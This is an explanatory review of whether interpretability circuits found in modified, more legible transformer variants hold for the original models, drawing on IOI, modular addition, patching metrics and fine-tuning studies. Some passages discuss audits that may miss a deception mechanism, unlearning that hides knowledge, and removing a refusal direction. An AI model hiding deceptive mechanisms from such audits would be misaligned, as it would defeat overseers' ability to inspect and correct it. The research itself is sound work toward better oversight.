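# Do mechanistic findings on an interpretability-tuned variant transfer to the original model?

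## What is an interpretability-tuned variant, and why study one?

An interpretability-tuned variant is a version of a neural network that researchers have altered to make its inner workings easier to study. Researchers use these variants in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by analyzing its internal calculations. The network they want to understand is the original model, which is usually the one people use. Since the variant is often one that nobody would deploy, most of the value of explaining it depends on whether the explanation also holds for the original.

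### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the updated vector as the sum of the old vector, the output of the layer's attention heads, and the output of its feed-forward part. This running total is called the residual stream, and every component reads from it and adds to it.

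Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then uses those weights to copy in a transformed mixture of their contents. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with high weights. The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result back along a fixed direction.

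Before a component reads the stream, a step called LayerNorm rescales it: LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the token's vector x, and γ and β are learned constants. Since σ depends on everything earlier components have written to the stream, each component's output affects how much the others' outputs are scaled. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

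Training aims to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the reported loss is the average over a large body of text. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in interpretability research, has a loss of about 3.1 on web text, according to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024). That corresponds to a typical probability of about 4.5% for the correct token. Two models with equal loss predict equally well on average, but this is only a loose behavioural match, and they may reach that loss in different ways.

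Researchers use two main units, features and circuits, to describe how a model produces its output. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents something recognisable, such as the French language or a refusal to answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the associated behaviour. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. The parts, called nodes, may be attention heads, neurons or features, and the connections, called edges, carry information between them.

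### A circuit and the experiments behind it

The standard example is a small grammatical task: completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and worked out how GPT-2 small performs it. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to being about 35 times as probable as the wrong name.

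Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three groups do the main work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) act at the last word. They pick up this record and use it to steer later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads also act at the last word. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

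The simplest experiment behind such a claim is ablation, which means switching a part off and seeing what the model loses. Setting the part's activity to zero is crude, because later parts may rely on its usual output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the activity with its average. They averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name occurred twice. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the remaining heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. That figure is one measure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes.

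Activation patching is a finer test, which measures what a given part of the model contributes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs of the model. The clean run uses the ordinary sentence and stores the activity of every part. The corrupted run uses a sentence with a different answer; for IOI, the second "John" is changed to "Mary", so that "John" becomes correct. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites one head's activity with the stored value from the clean run. If the output moves back towards "Mary", that head carries information the answer depends on. The usual score puts the corrupted run at 0 and the clean run at 1. If the clean run favours "Mary" by 3.5 logits and the corrupted run favours "John" by 3.5, a patch that makes the two names equally likely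 scores 0.5. Repeating this for all 144 heads shows which ones matter. Path patching tests a single edge in the same way.

The circuit researchers find depends on the method they use. Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise to the second name, instead of swapping it, identified a different set of heads. When they patched one head at a time and scored the effect by logit difference, they recovered only one of the three name movers. Comparing the circuits of two models therefore requires finding both with the same procedure.

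### Why dense models are hard to read

Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that almost none of their weights are zero, so nearly everything connects to nearly everything else. Researchers have also long complained that many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small networks trained on artificial data. When features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions, but they overlap somewhat.

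That complaint is weaker than it was. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features that researchers train separate networks to extract. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.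 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that some neurons are still genuinely polysemantic.

A model with legible neurons can still be hard to understand, because a single behaviour can involve many parts. IOI is about as simple as linguistic tasks get, yet its circuit has 26 heads even in GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that in larger models, circuits for seemingly simple tasks may span hundreds of heads and MLPs. The number of neurons involved also seems to grow with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions nearly unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty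 times as many as the smallest.

LayerNorm also makes it hard to measure how much one head raises the logit for "Mary". The head's output alone isn't enough, because the final rescaling depends on every other part of the model too. In the IOI work, Wang and colleagues left their estimates unscaled because the corrections they tried were complicated and changed little.

### Ways to get a more legible model

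Some researchers have responded by changing the model. Their methods differ in how much of the original survives.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Heimersheim used it to remove LayerNorm, an obstacle to interpretability, from GPT-2 small in stages, letting the other weights adjust after each removal. The variant starts from the original's weights and keeps the rest of its architecture and nearly all of its predictive performance. Heimersheim also gave an unmodified GPT-2 small the same further training. This plain fine-tuned control matters for any comparison because further training may change a model's internals even when no component is removed.

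Draye and colleagues also began with the weights of existing models, but fine-tuned these towards sparsity by penalising attention connections between tokens, and kept the cross-entropy loss close to its original value. Most of the architecture and the average quality of prediction carry over, while the training changes the routes along which information travels between tokens.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch with most of their weights fixed at zero. Such a model inherits nothing from any particular dense network, so in a further experiment they trained a sparse model together with bridges, learned maps that translate its activity into that of an existing dense model and back. The sparse model still doesn't inherit the dense model's weights, but it is trained to match the dense model's outputs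 and intermediate activity.

Pruning a model means removing weights or nodes from it. Engineers prune whole models so that they need fewer resources to run. Interpretability researchers more often prune to isolate the part that performs one task. Gao and colleagues did this by learning which nodes they could mean-ablate while keeping the loss on that task below a target. The remaining weights keep their old values unless the model is trained further. Pruning preserves the model's outputs only on the kinds of input that guided it, so a network pruned for indirect object identification (IOI) may be useless for anything else.

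In **distillation**, one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may be smaller or have a different architecture, and it may start from random weights, in which case the two have only their outputs in common. Distillation can also be combined with other methods, and Draye and colleagues found that adding a distillation loss made their sparse fine-tuning more stable.

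Related tools leave the original model unchanged and use a separately trained network to help interpret it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a model's activations using a few active features out of many. A crosscoder does this for two models at once to find which features they share. A transcoder produces outputs similar to those of a layer's feed-forward part, but uses sparse, readable features to do so. These tools are approximations too, and Barez and colleagues count them among the proxies whose fidelity needs checking.

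### From the variant back to the original

Whatever the method, the reasoning that leads back to the original takes the same form:

1. The variant behaves like the original.
2. Experiments on the variant uncover a circuit that produces the behaviour.
3. Therefore the original produces the behaviour with the same circuit.

Ablation and patching can settle the second step without supporting the third. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same output using different internal algorithms, so a variant may contain circuits that the original lacks.

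IOI illustrates how that could happen. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and both lead to "Mary". Suppose fine-tuning produced a variant that dropped the first signal and relied on the second. It would answer the ordinary test sentences correctly, and its circuit would be simpler and easier to draw, but a diagram of it would be wrong about GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues observed something similar in the original model. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this work took over the copying. This happened without any retraining. Fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it leaves much more room for such rearrangement.

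There are also reasons to expect findings to transfer. A fine-tuned variant inherits the original's weights, and there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to produce a new circuit where one already works. Rai and colleagues also review the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form even in models trained separately. If it held in full, findings on the variant would apply to the original. But neither of these arguments is a measurement of transfer. Heimersheim, whose variant is among the closest to its original, wrote that it was unknown whether insights from the model without LayerNorm would transfer, but took the fact that other techniques transfer between models as a sign that these insights might too.

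The difference between two mechanisms shows up in practice on unusual inputs. GPT-2 small relies on detecting which name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues could make it err more often by repeating both names. They inserted a short sentence about Mary between the opening and the final clause, so that her name, like John's, appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary sentences. A variant that used another method might match GPT-2 small on every standard IOI sentence but behave differently on these passages.

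Safety audits often focus on unusual inputs, and they examine the deployed model. That model is unlikely to be an interpretability-tuned variant. Heimersheim does not expect production models to give up LayerNorm, and Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Demand for evidence about models' internals is also growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their text, and that investigations of real incidents often depend on knowing what a model was computing when it acted. Studying a more interpretable variant can explain what the deployed model was computing only if the two share the relevant mechanism.

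A model's outputs alone are a poor guide to whether mechanistic findings on a variant transfer to the original. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had fine-tuned to forget hazardous knowledge, to improve safety and not legibility. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

The risk is greatest when an audit finds nothing. If researchers discover a circuit for deception in a variant, they can run the same ablations on the corresponding heads or neurons in the original, at least when the two share an architecture. If they find no such circuit, they have no specific components to test in the original. Barez and colleagues argue that the absence of a deception mechanism in the variant does not imply its absence in the original, and that a developer who approves the original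 on that basis is relying on an inspection of a different network.

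## What would it mean for a finding to transfer?

A finding transfers if what researchers learned from the variant is also true of the original. But "the same circuit" can mean several things, and two models may match in one sense but not another. The table separates five claims, from weakest to strongest, with examples in which a hypothetical original and variant both complete the indirect object identification (IOI) sentence with "Mary".

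| Claim | What it would mean here | How the next claim could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Both models rank "Mary" above "John". | One model represents which name came twice, the other only where it stood. |
| Same features | Both have a direction that stands for "John has occurred before". | Different heads write that direction. |
| Same components | The same heads matter in both models. | A shared head passes on the name to avoid in one model and the position to avoid in the other. |
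| Same causal roles | Each shared head does the same job in both. | The match holds on ordinary sentences but breaks down when both names occur twice. |
| Same algorithm on new kinds of input | Both models get the same unusual sentences right and wrong, for the same reasons. | |

The order is only rough. A distilled student with fewer heads than its teacher can't have all the same components, yet it might follow the same algorithm. How strong a claim researchers need depends on how they will use it. A monitor that reads one feature requires only that the feature exists in the original and means the same thing there. Predicting how a deployed model will behave in an untested situation requires the strongest claim.

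### Why equal outputs are not enough

The best-known example of different mechanisms behind equal outputs comes from modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping at 59. Many of the models represented each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k.

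From there an ordinary transformer appeared to add the two angles, a method known as Clock. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, which attention makes possible. Zhong and colleagues then fixed the attention weights at a constant value and found what looked like another method, which they named Pizza. It takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°. This requires only absolute values, which an MLP computes easily.

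Both models answered every sum correctly. The difference lay in the logits they gave to a candidate answer c:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in Pizza shrinks towards zero when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a 12-hour face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre but have different sums. The trained models compensated by combining several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention model with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the two numbers. The ordinary model's accuracy with only one circle did not depend on that distance.

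On this account, the two models had the same outputs and the same circular features, but attention had a different causal role in each. Someone might well fix the attention weights to make a transformer more readable, and here that change seemed to replace the algorithm. The evidence is indirect because Zhong and colleagues did not make either model for legibility, and they trained each from scratch instead of deriving one from the other.

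McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later challenged the contrast, arguing in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one procedure. They compare the two to programs that carry out the same search algorithm with different machine code. In this procedure, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are close together on one circle, and combining several circles leaves a single candidate.

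In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers trained hundreds of networks and re-examined models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock model, the first-layer neurons tuned to one circle formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza model, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variation. They concluded that Clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice.

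If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the field has lost its favourite example of two algorithms behind one behaviour. That would not make outputs better evidence of a shared algorithm, since they could show that the models were alike only by examining their neurons. They also found that a network forms a doughnut shape instead of a disc when it receives its two inputs side by side rather than added together. They consider the disc a flattened doughnut, so whether these networks "do the same thing" depends on the level of detail at which they are compared.

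Some pairs of systems have different mechanisms, but their outputs provably contain no information about the difference. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed one such pair in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a small network with feedback loops and a chain without any. Both give identical output probabilities for every input at the moment when an experimenter reads the output, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit for about 17 trials makes the correct system 20 times as likely as the other.

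He and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seed, the starting point for training. All six got between 98.9% and 99.8% of IOI prompts right. They then copied the activity of heads from a sentence with a different answer, looking for the smallest set of heads that would switch the model to that answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five models needed two. When the threshold was 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three, even though they shared a training recipe.

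### One network, many explanations

A model can have more than one circuit for the same behaviour, which makes it harder to compare circuits between models. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 possible interpretations of what its neurons computed, in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR.

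They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be running. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which gives some reason to hope that networks that perform more tasks are less ambiguous.

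Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique to be good enough, as long as it predicts what a model will do and lets people control it. They point to a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues objected that some interventions may work by activating pathways the model does not normally use. Wu and colleagues answered, in part, that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and control. That defence is weaker for transfer, because an explanation can be useful for controlling the variant and still fail to predict anything about the original. Researchers would therefore have to test its usefulness again on the original.

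Later studies found similar ambiguity in language models, although toy networks may also exaggerate the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models in the openly available Pythia family, using common words for some circuits and rarer words for others. The circuits contained different edges, even when the extraction was repeated with words of the same frequency. Yet edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The different circuits looked like alternative samples from one redundant mechanism.

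Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found redundancy among neurons. In three small language models, he chose 12 neurons for each two-step question and replaced their activity with values from a simpler question to change the answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation by proving that one task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, because a large model contains so many combinations of edges that some inevitably produce nearly the same result.

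By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so redundancy has to be measured in each case. Where circuits are redundant, a search may return one valid circuit for the variant and another for the original even if each model contains both. A mismatch between the circuit diagrams is then weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

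### When a simplified model meets new inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that a simplification can look faithful and still mislead. It is direct evidence about changes made for legibility, though the changes were mild, because the researchers simplified parts of trained models without retraining them.

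Their first task was matching brackets. Two-layer transformers were trained on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and had to close each bracket with the right type. The first layer seemed to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second used that depth to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket. The models scored perfectly on new sequences with familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfectly on unfamiliar arrangements, and about 75% on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

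Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at the current and earlier ones. They tried three simplifications:

- keeping only the few directions in which queries and keys varied most, by a method called singular value decomposition (SVD)
- grouping the vectors into clusters and replacing each vector with the nearest cluster's centre
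- giving all the attention to the single position with the highest score, called one-hot attention

The first two depend on data, and Friedman and colleagues fitted them to 1,000 training sequences. With just four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. The two models' predictions differed considerably on unfamiliar arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly. Clustering produced a similar gap. A researcher who trusted either simplification would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

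One-hot attention would have led to the opposite mistake, making the original model look more reliable than it was. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original often gave the right bracket the most attention but still spread some over others, and removing that extra attention improved accuracy.

The data-based simplifications seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that mattered only in harder cases. SVD keeps the directions that vary most in the sample, but a direction that varies little there may still be crucial on other data. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data would close some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

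In a second task, closer to practical use, four-layer models learned to predict the next character of Java code, and Friedman and colleagues used SVD to simplify one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, possibly because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The largest gaps appeared when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seemed to do this copying cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

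These were small models, and altering whole circuits at once might make the gaps larger or smaller. Still, the experiment shows that the weakest claim in the table can hold without the strongest. The outputs matched on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones the simplified model erred in either direction. In a related case, circuits in sparse models that were pruned to equal performance generalise differently.

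### How to measure a match

**Overlap.** The simplest comparison counts the components that two circuits share, but some will coincide by chance. If a model has N heads and the circuits contain K₁ and K₂ of them, two random selections would share K₁K₂/N on average. Take an original and a variant with 144 heads each, circuits of 20 heads in both, and 14 heads in common. Chance predicts 20 × 20/144, or about 2.8. A corrected score puts chance at 0 and identical circuits at 1:

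(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected) = (14 − 2.8) / (20 − 2.8) ≈ 0.65

The probability of an overlap at least this large comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without replacement. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives the formula for exactly k shared components:

p(k) = C(K₂, k) × C(N − K₂, K₁ − k) / C(N, K₁)

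C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The probability of sharing 14 or more heads by chance is less than one in a billion. But this assumes that every head was equally likely to be in the circuit. If the heads that matter for a task nearly always lie in the upper half of the network, the effective pool is 72 heads and the overlap expected by chance doubles to 5.6. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) allows for this by also comparing against random sets with the same distribution across layers.

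The measured overlap also depends on the denominator. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports shared components both as a fraction of the two circuits combined and as a fraction of the smaller one. In the example, these are 14/26 (54%) and 14/20 (70%). The two measures differ much more when one circuit is small, as variants' circuits often are. If a variant used seven heads, all of them among the original's 20, the first measure would be 35% and the second 100%.

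Whether a finding appears to transfer can depend even on how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examined dense and weight-sparse transformers trained separately to predict steps in simple proofs. The ten top-ranked heads overlapped strongly between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. When Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of edges was low throughout, sometimes close to chance.

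**Recovery.** Activation patching measures effects instead of counting parts. In terms of the logit differences in its three runs, the usual score is:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use the same formula to score a whole circuit. They run the model on the clean sentence but give every edge outside the circuit the activity it has on the corrupted one. A score near 1 means the circuit alone almost reproduces the model's performance.

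**Patching between models.** Researchers can also copy a component's activity from one model into the same component of the other while both read the same input. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching. If the models perform differently, the patched model's score shows how much of the difference that component accounts for.

An original and a well-made variant perform alike, so there is little difference between them to recover. Running the original on a corrupted sentence creates a larger difference. Suppose the original's logit difference on that sentence is −3.5, and patching in one head's activity from the original's run on the clean sentence raises it to 0. If patching in the same head's activity from the variant's clean run raises it to −0.7, the variant's head has 2.8/3.5, or 80%, of the original head's effect.

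A low score is harder to interpret. The variant may carry the same information in a different direction, which the original cannot use, and if the models have different architectures, the test requires a learned mapping between them. The score also depends on what is patched. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), moving a fine-tuned model's activity into the base model along one interpretable set of directions raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, so those features, though present, carried almost none of the fine-tuned model's improvement. Moving it along the directions in which the two models differed most raised accuracy to 73.0%.

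### Why high overlap does not prove equal function

In the 144-head example, 14 shared heads still leave six unshared, and those six could include all the name movers. The shared heads could also have different roles in the two models. The two lists of heads would match perfectly even if the variant's S-inhibition heads had lost one of their two signals.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits that two automatic methods found in GPT-2 small. Both methods' circuits shared many nodes with reference circuits found by direct intervention, but one method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better. Makou and colleagues found circuits that differed in structure but performed the same function. Because overlap doesn't reliably indicate shared function, it is best used to identify components worth comparing, with patching to establish what those components do.

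### Controls

Suppose the 14 shared heads are a real result. The mismatch in the other six could come from the change made for legibility, from further training of any kind, or from noise in the search. A plain fine-tuned control helps separate these causes. If the control also shares about 14 heads with the original, further training is enough to explain the mismatch. If it shares 19, the change made for legibility is more likely the cause. The control can help explain the mismatch, but the six heads differ from the original's whatever the cause.

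Researchers need several variants and several controls, each with a new seed. He and colleagues found that the seed alone can change the size of a circuit in GPT-2 models, and in one model the size went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training. Researchers also need to repeat the circuit search on each model, since Makou and colleagues got different edges from one model when they drew new examples. Small samples add further errors. When He and colleagues set the passing threshold half a percentage point above what any circuit achieved, a test on 100 prompts still passed a circuit 38% of the time.

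A test should include inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, preferably ones on which rival mechanisms would produce different answers, such as passages that repeat both names for IOI. The test should also be able to detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and they correctly detected the difference between the circuits with their method.

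Ablating random components is a useful baseline but not a sufficient one. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), ablating the selected heads had a large effect, while ablating random sets of five heads had almost none on average. Yavuz found a misleading case that passes this check. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with values from questions about other countries also did almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign that it carried information about the particular question. A transfer test that compared only zero ablations could wrongly count such neurons as a shared geography circuit.

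### Claims that something exists and claims that it is absent

A claim that a circuit exists barely depends on transfer, since researchers who find the circuit in the variant can retest it on the original. He et al. prove that such a test is valid no matter how researchers found the candidate circuit, as long as they count only evidence gathered after proposing it.

These tests don't always need many prompts. In five chat models, He and colleagues needed 120 to 200 prompts to establish that removing one direction stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Removing it cut the models' refusal rates on such requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%.

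Claims of absence are much harder to establish, even within one model. To show that no smaller set of heads would be enough, He and colleagues had to rule out each one. This took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for pairs. Larger sets quickly become too numerous to check, and a search over heads does not rule out mechanisms spread across neurons.

If a search of the variant doesn't find a mechanism, concluding that the original lacks it also requires evidence that making the variant would have preserved it. Researchers could test this by planting known mechanisms in copies of the original, making a variant from each copy, and counting how many the search still finds. If it missed 3 of 20, they could estimate that it misses about 15% of mechanisms like the planted ones, so a search that found nothing could still be wrong.

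## How much do circuits change under ordinary fine-tuning?

Most ways of making an existing model more legible involve training it further, which can change its circuits whatever the purpose. Ordinary fine-tuning provides a baseline for that change. A mechanism found in a variant is more likely to exist in the original if circuits usually survive fine-tuning. But if teaching a model arithmetic rewrites its circuits, we can't assume that fine-tuning for legibility preserves them. All the evidence in this section is indirect, because the training was meant to change the models' abilities or behavior, not to make them easier to interpret.

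### The same circuit after fine-tuning

The argument that fine-tuning preserves circuits dates to *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024), which compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic. Goat's developers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. FLoat's training adjusted the original weights directly.

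The task was to keep track of objects in seven boxes. The prompt lists what is in each box ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", so the right answer is "apple". LLaMA-7B answered 66% of the prompts correctly and Vicuna 67%. The two models fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although that training didn't involve tracking objects.

Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in LLaMA-7B that was as accurate as the full model. They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and mean-ablated the rest. The circuit retained 97% of Vicuna's accuracy and 88% to 89% of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right.

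The same heads might still have had different functions in different models, so the researchers also tested what information the heads passed on. They took one passage with a question about its first box and another with a question about its third. When they copied the activity of certain heads from the second passage into the first, the model answered with the third object in the first passage. In all four models, those heads carried the position of the answer, not the object itself or the label on the box.

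The researchers also used cross-model activation patching to copy head outputs from the arithmetic models into LLaMA-7B. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object at the end raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, so the models still represented this information in compatible ways.

Prakash and colleagues concluded that working out how a fine-tuned model performs a task reveals how the base model performs it, but their evidence is somewhat weaker for inference in that direction. When they searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained LLaMA's 72. A researcher who had started with Goat would have got the algorithm right, but about 100 of the heads they identified would not have been part of LLaMA's circuit.

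*How does fine-tuning affect your model?* similarly reports that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities in experiments on synthetic tasks, which used pruning and probing.

### Tasks the model has to learn

LLaMA-7B could already track boxes fairly well before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that this made its circuit more likely to be preserved, and chose five kinds of math problems that their models mostly failed at first. Pythia-1.4B, for example, continued 16% of number sequences correctly before fine-tuning and 92% after all its weights were fine-tuned on them.

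They used EAP-IG to look for circuits at a series of checkpoints during training. This method uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried its activity from a corrupted prompt, which is much faster than patching every edge. They kept the top 5% of edges each time and counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit between checkpoints. Relative to the size of the initial circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers stayed nearly the same. Edges also changed more than nodes in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

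The method itself produces part of the contrast between nodes and edges. A node stays in such a circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so edges would change faster than nodes even if the edge changes were random. An edge with a score near the cut-off also counts as changed every time its score crosses it. The circuits before and after fine-tuning also explain different behaviour, since the model's answers were mostly wrong before fine-tuning.

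Some of the edge changes were clearly real, though. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave extra training capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% with five random layers.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits during supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, training each model on a target task while trying to preserve its performance on another. They measured change by adding up how much each edge's causal effect had shifted since the start of training. Attention components changed considerably more than MLPs. Fine-tuning replaced many important components even for a pronoun task on which the model started above 85%.

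Their measure cannot by itself distinguish a new circuit from an old one whose edges have become stronger, because both change the edges' effects. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers located the 800 most important components for arithmetic in the model before fine-tuning, froze everything else, and fine-tuned only those 800. This worked no better than training 800 random components. Choosing components from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model worked substantially better. The initial circuit was therefore a poor guide to which components needed training. This does not show that the initial circuit had disappeared, since a component can matter to a task without needing to change.

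### From base model to assistant

The most common large change to a language model is turning a base model, which continues text, into an instruct model, which answers requests. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They may then train the model on preferences between pairs of answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers.

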